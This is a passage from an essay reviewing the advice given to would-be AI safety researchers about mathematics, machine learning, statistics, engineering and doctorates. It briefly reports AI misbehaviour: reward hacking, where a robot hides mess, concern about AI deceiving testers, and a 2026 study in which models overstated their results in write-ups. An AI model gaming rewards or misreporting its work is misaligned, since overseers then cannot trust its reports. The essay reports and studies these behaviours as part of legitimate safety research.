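Faster proofs might also have changed the institute's decision to close its agent foundations team, which it made because the work was going so slowly. With today's AI, three or four theorists could test conjectures in a week that would once have taken them a year. But the institute wrote in 2020 that its research often stalled because people were looking at a problem in the wrong way or had no simple formalism in which to test an intuition. Faster proofs help only after somebody has found the formalism, although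 AI may well become good at finding it too.

Students still have good reason to learn some mathematics, but less reason than ever to study 22 subjects. Turner forgot most of his theorems but could still read a formal claim and see what it assumed, which is the skill someone needs to check an AI's work. Proof checkers may make this skill easier to acquire because they point out mistakes immediately. One reader of Soares's account of his eighteen weeks already found such a program as addictive as the *Legend of Zelda* games. But students who can have an AI solve any exercise may never do enough exercises themselves to notice when a definition is wrong.

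## Advice about machine learning, statistics and engineering

Helm ranked machine learning seventeenth among his 22 subjects in 2013, and Soares left it out of the first version of his guide a year later. By March 2019 the institute was asking for engineers in a notice at the top of that guide. In 2026, a newcomer to technical AI safety usually starts by learning how neural networks train. The institute probably came to the subject late in part because of Yudkowsky's views. He had explained in several blog posts in late 2008 why he did not intend to use neural networks.

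### The case against neural networks

In *Failure By Analogy* (November 2008), Yudkowsky criticized people who expected a neural network to think because it was like a brain. He wrote that the usual kind of network resembled a brain about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim", and asked why nobody compared it to an earthworm's brain. Early inventors gave their flying machines flapping wings because birds have them, and the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers also looked at birds, but they calculated that their plane would fly, and the calculation didn't depend on any likeness to birds.

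Yudkowsky suggested imagining that reality answers an argument with "So what?" and asking how much right one would have to be shocked. An astronomer who predicts Mercury's position next July, using a theory that has held to 14 decimal places, would have good reason to be shocked if the planet turned up somewhere else, but someone who expects house prices to rise because they have risen for twenty years would have no such reason if they fell. He put the brain argument in the same class as the one about house prices, which were falling when he wrote this in the autumn of 2008.

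Several commenters replied that analogies are good for generating guesses, as long as somebody checks the guesses afterwards. Another expected that scientists would be able to scan and simulate a whole human brain within 15 to 20 years, so anyone designing an AI from scratch (the "airplane") had that long to succeed first. The predicted period began in 2023, but nobody has simulated a human brain yet, and the people designing AI from scratch are far ahead.

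The day before, Yudkowsky had written about the history of the technique. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is high enough. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the rule is

yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

No amount of training will teach it to recognise when exactly one of its two inputs is on (1) and the other is off (0):

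1. When only the first input is on, the answer should be yes, so w₁ + b > 0.
2. When only the second is on, the answer should also be yes, so w₂ + b > 0.
3. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.
4. When both are off, the answer should be no, so b ≤ 0. When both are on, it should again be no, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.
5. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts step 3.

An extra layer of units in the middle solves the problem, but for years researchers had no good way to train one. They eventually found backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how the error depends on each weight, so that gradient descent can adjust them all. Yudkowsky wrote that if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed that finding this method took three days at most. By his count it took seventeen years, and he saw the delay as a warning to anyone who thought safety theory could wait until AI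 was close.

He saw some merit in neural networks, which he thought involved deeper mathematics than the logic programs they competed with and were even easier to analyse. He mainly objected to their promoters, who had marketed them as a rebellion against logic and treated every failure of logical AI as evidence for neural networks. He also noted that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years too, and told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons".

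Yudkowsky turned to safety in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, on 7 December. He recalled a man who asked whether he was using neural networks and was disappointed to hear "I think emphatically not". The man thought the networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody had any idea how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Even if you got it to work, you couldn't predict that anything good would come of it, and for all you knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

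He then listed five ways people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence. They could buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best neural networks on it, wait for the internet to become intelligent, type in a huge number of common-sense facts, copy a brain from scans, or rerun evolution. He conceded that copying a brain and rerunning evolution would work eventually, given enough resources. He did not say this about the supercomputer approach, although it is by far the closest of the five to what AI companies later did.

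A day earlier, Yudkowsky's debating partner, Hanson (2008), had been no keener on the idea. *Shared AI Wins* called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Hanson thought an AI would need an enormous amount of ready-made content, and spoke up for Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since the 1980s. This was also wrong, since language models get most of their abilities from raw text. But Hanson came closer than Yudkowsky to describing the AI of 2026. When Yudkowsky questioned him in the comments, he said that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training a model on a large part of everything people have written is a very direct way to do that. He also suggested that some systems are just "a mass of details", with no great insight to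 find.

### Whether he was wrong

Yudkowsky's point about analogies was correct, but it was a poor guide to what to study. An argument can be far too weak to prove anything and still be strong enough to act on. Suppose a student in 2008 gave neural networks a 5% chance of leading to general AI, and thinking about the brain raised this to 15%. The student shouldn't be shocked if neural networks failed, but that chance would easily justify taking one course on them, especially if no other approach looked better. The posts were about what people were entitled to believe, but a reader deciding what to learn could easily take them as a list of things to ignore.

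LessWrong members still argue about whether Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail. His defenders say he was only attacking a bad argument for them. They say he got the timing wrong, as nearly everybody did, because in 2008 even enthusiasts had little to show beyond programs that read handwritten digits. His critics reply that his posts don't sound like he expected neural networks to succeed. The critics seem to be right, because Yudkowsky has since treated it as a failed prediction. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had doubted that deep learning would get from early successes such as AlphaGo to general AI.

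It was possible to do better at the time. In a 2011 interview with a LessWrong member, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He based this partly on the growth of computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal, and partly on new discoveries about the brain, which mattered much less.

The safety worry has held up far better, and Yudkowsky has only become more insistent about it. In his 2023 TED talk he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and called them "giant, inscrutable matrices". *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a LessWrong post from the same year, gives the example of a single block in a model that might measure 4,096 by 512 by 1,024, or more than two billion numbers. Training starts with random values and adjusts them bit by bit, so no programmer chose any of them.

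The same post questions whether an AI made from other components would be any easier to understand. This is a good challenge, and Yudkowsky's own remark from 2008 supports it. He had found networks easier to analyse than logic programs because more of the thinking happened on the chip, where he could inspect it, and less in the head of the person who typed in the facts. A rule-based program as capable as a language model would presumably need more rules than any one person could follow, but nobody has built one, so the comparison is a guess.

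LessWrong members reread the old posts in 2012. In the discussion of *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that nobody understands. People could therefore get AI to work without understanding it, but that made the safety problem more urgent. Soares gave the institute's answer in *MIRI’s Approach* (2015). He accepted that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal theory of probability, but said they would have lacked the tools to understand their own algorithms. For a machine smarter than its makers, he wanted both test results and a solid explanation of why its search would find only acceptable solutions.

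If neural networks might work, and nobody could make them safe without understanding them, then it made sense for a student worried about AI to learn a great deal about them. Yudkowsky obscured this conclusion by doubting that neural networks would succeed. A reader who shared his worry but ignored his forecast could have been among the first people to work on interpretability.

### A list of names on LessWrong

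Some people gave better advice. Goetz and Goertzel had both recommended neural networks to Mak in 2006, and a pure mathematician later wrote a LessWrong post urging readers to get to know the people in machine learning. The post must predate the institute's 2013 renaming, because it uses the name SIAI. The mathematician suggested reading the Wikipedia page of each person on its list of notable machine learning researchers, then exploring their home pages and bibliographies to find out which journals and papers mattered. The mathematician warned that readers would soon feel overwhelmed, but said this was normal for anyone without a PhD in the subject, and also recommended *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman.

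The mathematician's reason was that these people were much more likely than average to be connected to those Yudkowsky called "the programmers of Friendly AI", for example through their future graduate students or other intellectual descendants. This was a good guess, since Geoffrey Hinton was among the best-known researchers in the field, and his student Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and, in 2023, led its largest alignment effort with Leike. The institute listed theorems for students to learn, but hardly anyone else advised them on which researchers to watch.

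### Bayesian and frequentist statistics

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* took a side in the old argument between Bayesian and frequentist statistics. Helm listed a course on Bayesian statistics two places before machine learning, and warned that students who learned the "wrong method" would pick up a collection of makeshift tools that "often break silently and without warning". He meant frequentism, which most universities taught. He suggested that students avoid having their "lunch eaten by Bayesians" by learning the correct method from the start.

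The two schools would treat a safety test differently. Suppose a company tries an AI system on 300 tasks and the system never does anything dangerous.

A frequentist wants a procedure with a guaranteed error rate. If a system misbehaves on 1% of tasks, the chance that it gets through 300 of them without an incident is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a company passes only systems that complete 300 test tasks without misbehaving, it will wrongly pass at most about 5% of the systems that misbehave at least 1% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever anyone believed beforehand. But the company can't use it alone to work out how likely this particular system is to be dangerous. Even when the guarantee holds, every system the company passes will be dangerous if every system it tests is dangerous.

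A Bayesian starts with a prior probability and updates it. Two testers agree that the system either never misbehaves or does so on 0.5% of tasks. A system of the second kind would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. One tester began at 50% for the dangerous kind, which is odds of 1 to 1, and the other at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. After the tests,

1 × 0.22 = 0.22, so the first tester is at 18%

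9 × 0.22 ≈ 2, so the second is at 67%

They do get a direct answer to the question they care about, but the answers are far apart because their priors were.

Steinhardt, the machine learning student who had argued with Yudkowsky about statistical guarantees in 2013, defended frequentist methods in a 2014 LessWrong post, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He argued that a Bayesian calculation is only as good as its prior, and that with complicated models people usually can't write down a prior they believe or carry out the exact calculation. He added that an approximation to the best method needn't be a good method. He also argued that frequentists don't have to assume that their model is correct or that every observation comes from the same source.

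His best example is about betting on horses. You know nothing about racing, but before each race you can see how a billion other people are betting. Steinhardt said that after a fairly small number of races you can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of them. One way to do it is this:

1. Give every bettor a weight of 1.
2. Before each race, pick a bettor at random, with chances in proportion to the weights, and copy that person's bet.
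3. After the race, score each bettor's loss from 0 to 1, and multiply their weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how quickly you lose faith in people.

With N bettors, T races and a suitable η, your expected total loss is at most

(loss of the best bettor) + √(T × ln N / 2)

The natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7, so over 10,000 races the extra loss is at most √(10,000 × 20.7 / 2) ≈ 322, or about 0.03 per race. With only a thousand bettors the bound would be 186, so having a million times as many people to choose from less than doubles it. The bound requires no assumptions about the horses. It holds even if the races change character halfway through or somebody fixes them, as long as the cheat can't foresee your random choices.

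A Bayesian could point out that multiplying weights by how well people did closely resembles Bayes' theorem. The guarantee's limits matter more for safety. It covers the total loss over many races, and assumes that the loss in any single race is at most 1. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that behaves well 10,000 times and then does something nobody can recover from, which a good average does not prevent.

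Helm was right that people should learn Bayesian reasoning, which is useful whenever someone has to weigh a few pieces of unusual evidence, but his advice to avoid frequentist methods was bad. Safety researchers in 2026 routinely report error rates and standard errors, as Kundu and colleagues did for their language models, and a student who had learned to despise these methods would have had to learn them later. Neural network developers mostly didn't use Bayesian methods either. They usually looked for one set of weights that worked well rather than calculating probabilities over all possible sets.

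### Concrete problems

In June 2016 a group of machine learning researchers gave newcomers something to work on that didn't require the institute's mathematics. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five kinds of accident, using the example of a cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (side effects).
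- It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or closes its eyes (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers but not a phone somebody dropped, and it can't ask about every object (oversight).
- It tries out new ways to mop, and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learned to clean offices, and somebody sends it to a factory (a change of surroundings).

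Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had been two of the three sceptics at the 2013 meeting, and their co-author Christiano had worked on the Löbian obstacle. None of the accidents in the paper requires a superintelligence, and a student with one computer could reproduce several of them in a simple simulated world. Turner's penalty for side effects, two years later, was an attempt to solve the vase problem. The paper gave less guidance on what to do if a system became clever enough to deceive its testers, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky most.

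A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how much one could get done by building things. They wanted to train a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise and very hard to define in code. So they showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked better. A network learned to give each clip a score R, so that

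P(people prefer A to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, for example, the network predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The researchers then trained the robot to get high scores. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The researchers needed calculus, probability, and a lot of patient programming, but no model theory.

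MIRI moved in the same direction, though less far. In September 2016 it added a note to its research guide announcing its machine learning agenda, and the guide's basics came to include statistics and machine learning. The guide pointed readers who wanted practical familiarity to Andrew Ng's online course, but it still described MIRI's research as much closer to pure mathematics than to practical machine learning.

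### "Just dive in"

In November 2018 Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, wrote *ML engineering for AI safety and robustness* with the staff of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. She explained that safety teams increasingly wanted to test ideas by building prototypes and needed engineers to do so. The guide drew on her own experience and that of Daniel Ziegler, who had left a PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks, and got a job at OpenAI. Both advised readers to just get started, and a good way was to pick published machine learning papers and program the methods from scratch until the results matched.

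This has a great advantage over a reading list, because a beginner can tell whether it is working. If the paper reports a score of 400 and your program gets 30, you have misunderstood something. At forty hours a week, Ziegler's six weeks come to 240 hours, about half of what Soares spent on his textbooks. Ziegler had a strong background in machine learning, though, so a programmer new to it should have expected to take longer.

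Ziegler's next project also showed why a safety team needs careful engineers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu et al., 2019) applied the method from the backflip experiment to text. A change to the researchers' code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people had rated worst. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. They were asleep while the model trained, and woke up to find it writing only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. Yudkowsky's page for seed AI programmers had demanded brilliance partly because a subtle mistake might be disastrous. He was right about the danger of such mistakes, but an automatic alarm would have been the best protection against this one.

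In March 2019 MIRI gave similar advice at the top of its guide, telling people with a background in computer science or software to apply for its workshops on AI risk and for jobs as engineers. It said they didn't need "any prior familiarity with our research". Five years earlier, the purpose of the same page had been to familiarize readers with that research. People who still wanted theory could try Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points, which are values that a function leaves unchanged. He had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful, and the later classes much less so.

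The engineers described in the notice would work on the secret project, which was looking for an alternative to networks trained by gradient descent, so the notice did not mean that the institute had converted to machine learning. A few months earlier, it had hired Edward Kmett, one of the best-known programmers in Haskell, the functional language that Helm had recommended. An engineer who joined in 2019 might therefore have learned less about the systems that came to dominate AI than one who joined OpenAI.

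By June 2022 MIRI had changed the advice again. It was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops. It referred readers with further questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs safety experiments on language models.

### Advice on interpretability in 2025

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and teaches through the mentoring programme MATS, has probably written more advice for newcomers than anyone else in his field. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (September 2025), he told them to spend no more than a month on the basics, whereas a full-time student taking four courses a semester would need nearly three years for Helm's list. He then recommended small projects of one to five days each, followed by sprints of one to two weeks, with a decision after each sprint about whether the idea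 deserves another.

Nanda's plan depends on how quickly people get feedback on different skills. You find out within minutes whether your code runs, but it can take months to discover that you chose a bad question. Ten short projects therefore teach more about choosing questions than one year-long project, although they make it harder to attempt anything that needs a year. He encouraged readers to use language models as tutors and programming assistants. He also told beginners to treat an exciting result as probably false until they had tried hard to disprove it.

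The work of Nanda's own team shows how quickly specialised skills can lose their value. Many newcomers had learned to use sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to separate a model's internal activity into features a person can understand. In March 2025 the team reported that these did worse than a simple linear probe at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and made them a lower priority. Like Rosenblatt's perceptron, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs, in this case the model's internal activity values, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues said they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now preferred problems on which they could measure progress, and tried the simplest method first.

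Yudkowsky could say that this supports his old worry. Nanda himself has said that researchers do not know what deep networks do, and that something like a brain scan is far from an explanation. Still, a probe that detects a dangerous request is useful even if nobody can explain the rest of the model.

### Engineering when AI writes the code

Olsson's guide responded to a shortage in 2018, when there were more ideas for experiments than people who could get the experiments to run. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and a language model can reproduce many of the papers that Ziegler might have practised on, quickly and without supervision.

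This doesn't speed research up as much as one might expect. Suppose that programming takes 60% of the time on a project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project now takes

0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of the time it took before

so it goes a little over twice as fast. Programming has shrunk to 13% of the work, and the remaining 87% goes on choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding whether to believe the answer. Someone who is only good at programming has become much less useful to such a project, while someone who is good at the rest can do twice as many.

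Two studies give some evidence about how well AI does the rest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

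Models in 2026 are worst at choosing what to try and doubting their own success, the same skills Nanda tells beginners to practise. A student should still learn to program neural networks, because it is very hard to spot a false result in an experiment one doesn't understand. But getting the code to run no longer proves much. A better exercise is to let an AI write the experiment and then look for mistakes in it, for instance by scrambling the labels in the data. If the method still seems to work when there is nothing left to learn, the experiment is flawed.

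It is less clear how long this advice will last. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so nobody can tell how much they would have found without it. "Become an engineer" was good advice for about seven years. Anyone who now tells students to develop research judgement instead is assuming that the students will acquire it before models do.

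## Advice about doctorates and universities

Universities already taught research judgement through the doctorate, in which a student spends several years on original research under a supervisor. Several of the most prominent members of the early mailing lists had a low opinion of doctorates, including one who had a doctorate himself.

### Distrust on the mailing lists

When Mak told SL4 in 2006 that he was about to start a PhD, he received long lists of subjects and a warning from Goetz: "Do not trust the university to tell you what you need to know." Goetz's own department had offered only one computer science class that touched on anything he now considered useful, an introduction to artificial life. He thought the purpose of getting a PhD was to get a PhD, not to learn. Goertzel answered that a student could do both. He said that a department teaches what it wants its students to know,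 but that he had learned a great deal of mathematics in his own programme while pursuing stranger interests on the side. He added that some universities let students design their own interdisciplinary PhD.

Neither of them told Mak to stay away. Yudkowsky had been harsher on his page for seed AI programmers. He wrote there that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but that he wouldn't hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them.

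In November 2002, when the institute was raising money for a research fellowship, Hal Finney urged Yudkowsky on the Extropians list to get a degree, because credentials would make him more credible and help him raise funds. Finney pointed out that Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had needed one too. Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, replied that Drexler was one of the main reasons not to bother. Drexler had got his doctorate, and the people who made fun of nanotechnology without offering any numbers went on doing so. Yudkowsky believed that scientists would accept an unwelcome theory once experiments supported it, but that until then a Nobel Prize would sway them more than any amount of mathematics. He put the chance of selling his theory to academic AI researchers at "effectively zero", and said that if a doctorate turned out to be useful, the institute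 could recruit someone who had one.

Yudkowsky was also worried about time. Finney had never believed in a Singularity by 2008, but Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the world suddenly needed a theory of Friendly AI that year, adding, "Can I have those six years back?" His worry made sense given his forecast, but the forecast was wrong. If he had enrolled the following autumn, he would have finished in about 2009, the year LessWrong opened.

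In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (December 2008), Yudkowsky returned to Drexler's example. He argued that most people who dismissed his own ideas did so because they sounded like science fiction, and only afterwards noticed that he had no PhD. If he got one, he predicted, they would tell him to come back when he had tenure. A commenter replied that a judgement can rest on several things at once, including credentials and what qualified reviewers say, and advised him to care less about average people than about experts who could build on his work.

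I think the commenter was right. Researchers at DeepMind took Turner's conference paper on power-seeking more seriously than older essays with the same basic idea, so academic form did change some minds. A doctorate is the usual way to learn to write such a paper, though not the only one.

### A field without a curriculum

Yudkowsky made a more careful argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter in the essay collection that Muehlhauser later wanted to mail to bright students. He thought that enough was known to start work on Friendly AI, but that the knowledge was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, information theory and AI. He wrote that there was "no curriculum that has already prepared a large pool of existing researchers".

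He also cited the ten-year rule, that nobody does outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. By his account, Mozart began composing symphonies at four but needed another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. People who wanted to make progress on Friendly AI therefore had to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them. This was good advice about timing, since someone who began in 2006, when he drafted the chapter, would have been ready in 2016, when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine learning researchers something to work on.

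Yudkowsky didn't think money could speed this up. If the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant and produce "a mess of false solutions". While the subject was unfashionable, he could at least assume that people who talked about it were interested in it. He preferred multi-year grants for unproven young scientists who had come to the subject on their own.

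Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that research became more empirical and its assumptions came under more scrutiny when money and talent arrived, after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the successes of deep learning. That is better than Yudkowsky had feared, although by then researchers also had much better systems to study.

The chapter is a weaker argument against universities than it may seem. Universities taught all seven subjects on his list but had no programme that combined them and no supervisor who cared about the result. Students could also already apply for a funded doctorate, which in a tolerant department was quite close to the multi-year grant he wanted for young scientists.

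### The case for graduate school

By 2015, Andrew Critch often heard friends who cared about existential risk say that graduate school was a waste of time and that it was better to practise the necessary skills on one's own. In *Deliberate Grad School*, he agreed that a PhD wouldn't make anybody do good, but thought a self-driven student could use one to gain skills and contacts, perhaps more productively than through many alternatives.

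Critch recommended mathematics, statistics, philosophy or theoretical computer science, because they leave students more free time than laboratory sciences do. As a mathematics student, he had used his spare time to help found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Alumni of those workshops later created the Future of Life Institute, whose conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico brought in $10 million from Elon Musk. Several of the conference's organisers were graduate students, and Critch suggested running seminars as practice for such events. He also recommended teaching calculus to undergraduates who aren't very interested, as good preparation for explaining AI safety to sceptics.

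Critch warned that students surrounded by professors tend to assume they must become professors. He turned down his first choice of postdoctoral job, traded stocks for a while, and then joined MIRI. He thought he might have done more valuable work during his PhD if he had decided earlier not to take the usual next step.

Some readers doubted Critch's claim about free time. One had never met anyone in a rigorous programme who had a lot of it and could pass the qualifying exams without much study. This is a serious objection because several of Critch's best examples come from what he did outside his thesis work, and a slower student would finish the thesis and perhaps do little else.

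Other readers welcomed *Deliberate Grad School* in its LessWrong discussion. One was struck by how much value in academia they had failed to notice. Another had complained for years that the community shared Yudkowsky's biases, "including anti-academic sentiment", and particularly disliked Muehlhauser's attacks on academic philosophy. The same reader pointed out that philosophers had hosted a decision theory conference in Cambridge that the institute attended. A professional philosopher agreed that the hostility was silly, but thought that much of mainstream philosophy did use archaic methods. The discussion then turned to whether mathematical objects exist, and one exasperated participant resolved to "go do a PhD thesis on how abstraction works".

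Rohin Shah completed a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and then joined DeepMind's safety team. In *FAQ*, Shah (2021) distinguishes people who lead research from people who help with it. Leading depends more on research taste, the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing, while helping depends more on technical skill. Shah argues that research leads often need a PhD because it is hard to learn how to do research anywhere else. Mentorship programmes and independent research are alternatives, but few people move from helping to leading.

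Developing research taste is the best reason to get a doctorate, and it matters more now that AI does so much of the engineering. But universities don't teach it directly. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a later guide by a doctoral student, notes that students get very little deliberate instruction in how to do a PhD. Much therefore depends on whether the supervisor reads drafts and objects to bad ideas. Shah's advice also doesn't mean that people should stay at a university afterwards. In a later interview with Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, he called company safety teams probably the biggest influence on how safe AI systems are in practice.

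Shah also had the option, which Mak lacked in 2006, of working on AI safety openly with a supervisor who thought it mattered. Students gained that option in 2016, when Stuart Russell, the textbook author, founded the Berkeley centre.

### Chris Olah and Paul Christiano

Two of the best-known people in the field took very different routes. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, described his in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He was a first-year student when police raided the home of someone he knew from a Toronto technology club. The man had been recording the positions of temporary cameras installed for the G20 summit, and an officer mistook his hobby chemicals for explosives. Olah went to the bail hearings and later took a year off university to attend the trial, where the man was acquitted of all charges.

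He didn't go back, because in 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, a two-year grant of $100,000 for people under 20 to work on their own projects. He then spent four years at Google Brain, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led OpenAI's interpretability team, and left with colleagues to start Anthropic. He also helped found an academic journal, *Distill*, without having a degree.

Olah thinks the fellowship's approval helped him even more than its money. The adults in his life hadn't supported his plans, but they "totally came around" once someone gave him $100,000. As Finney would have recognised, Olah did need a credential, though he got one much faster than he could have earned a doctorate.

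He also had to find other ways to get what a supervisor provides. To develop taste, he suggests listing possible research problems and asking a mentor to score each from one to ten, which is much quicker than spending a year on a bad problem. For technique, he recommends programming side by side with someone skilled. He sometimes spent a week on a single email to a researcher whose work he had studied. His early contributions combined a fair knowledge of machine learning with a fair ability to draw, and he thinks he may have been the best in the world at that combination for a while.

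People often write to ask Olah whether they should go to university, and he thinks almost all of them should. In his experience, skipping university takes unusual self-discipline. A good test is whether someone has already finished a large project that nobody made them do.

Paul Christiano did a doctorate in theoretical computer science while active on LessWrong. As a student he took part in the institute's workshops. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and by late 2025 was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His career closely fits Critch's advice, since he chose one of the flexible subjects and used his doctorate to do more than write a thesis.

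It is tempting to conclude that a doctorate makes no difference, but two successes are very weak evidence. Suppose that 300 people who cared about AI safety took a doctorate, that 300 similar people left university early, and that each person with a doctorate had a 1-in-100 chance of a career like Christiano's. If leaving early is just as good, the chance that both groups produce at least one such success is

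(1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)² ≈ 0.90

If leaving early makes success ten times less likely, the chance is

(1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) × (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) ≈ 0.25

One success of each kind favours the first theory by less than 4 to 1. Nobody knows how large the groups were, but with 3,000 people in each, both chances would be at least 95%, and the two careers would be almost no evidence for either theory over the other.

Critch and Olah might each have done well by either route. Critch recommends graduate school to self-driven people, and Olah recommends skipping university only to self-driven people. If being self-driven makes both routes work, then part of each route's apparent benefit comes from the kind of people who choose it. Students who aren't self-driven would at least get deadlines at a university.

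### The cost of distance from universities

Individuals could do well outside universities, but working apart from them may have harmed the field. Transformer describes AI safety researchers as having built a parallel system, with their own training programmes, funders and places to publish. The system is fast, but outsiders find it hard to enter or trust. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

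The most concrete complaint comes from researchers in natural-language processing, who have said that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods. A literature review for a thesis is supposed to prevent this. *Transformer* also cites a paper comparing research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper describes the risk as serious but warns that a small group of people who expect dangerous AI may be too quick to find signs of it.

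There are good reasons for avoiding the academic system too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in machine learning has become so poor that ICML, a major conference, had to condemn reviewers for handing the job to ChatGPT. Universities also can't afford to train leading models. (*Transformer* has a stake in the subject itself, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.)

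Insiders have made some of the same criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether the movement had made any big mistakes. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract argument, mainly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Eight said it was too insular, but only two of them argued for more contact with academia. Others wanted better relations with people who work on AI ethics, more respect for the social sciences, or less jargon. Four of the 17 thought that people didn't think for themselves enough and deferred to a few leaders, including Christiano.

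Only two of the 17 interviewees made the academic criticism, but McLean points out that the other 15 didn't necessarily disagree, because the subject didn't come up in every interview. Most of the other complaints are also about things a good university department might have helped with, such as contact with other disciplines and tests of abstract claims. *Transformer* and McLean aren't fully independent sources, because both quote Krueger and Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, which published McLean's interviews. McLean also approached staff at MIRI, which several people criticised, but none was available to respond.

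Evan Hubinger, one of the 17, defended MIRI's approach. He said that when MIRI did its most theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of his interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. This is a fair defence of doing theory, but it doesn't explain why so much of the theory appeared on a forum instead of in journals.

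### Whether there was anywhere else to go

The usual reply is that academic AI researchers ignored the subject, so people who cared about it had to organise outside universities. There is good evidence for this. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place, and that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. Burden et al. also trace much of the discussion in the 2000s to online communities and a few research centres.

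But one of those centres was Bostrom's at Oxford, so universities weren't completely closed to the subject. A student could also get excellent training in a related topic, as Legg did with his doctorate on ideal agents. Mak couldn't have found a department that taught Friendly AI in 2006, but he could have studied statistics or machine learning at a university and discussed safety on SL4 in the evenings. Although academic neglect was a good reason to start an outside community, it didn't justify telling members that a doctorate was worse than useless.

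The reply is also much weaker for recent years. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside academia usually gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. His list didn't include a lack of interest from academics. By late 2025, according to Saphra, safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which had no shortage of students.

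## How far the advice changed careers

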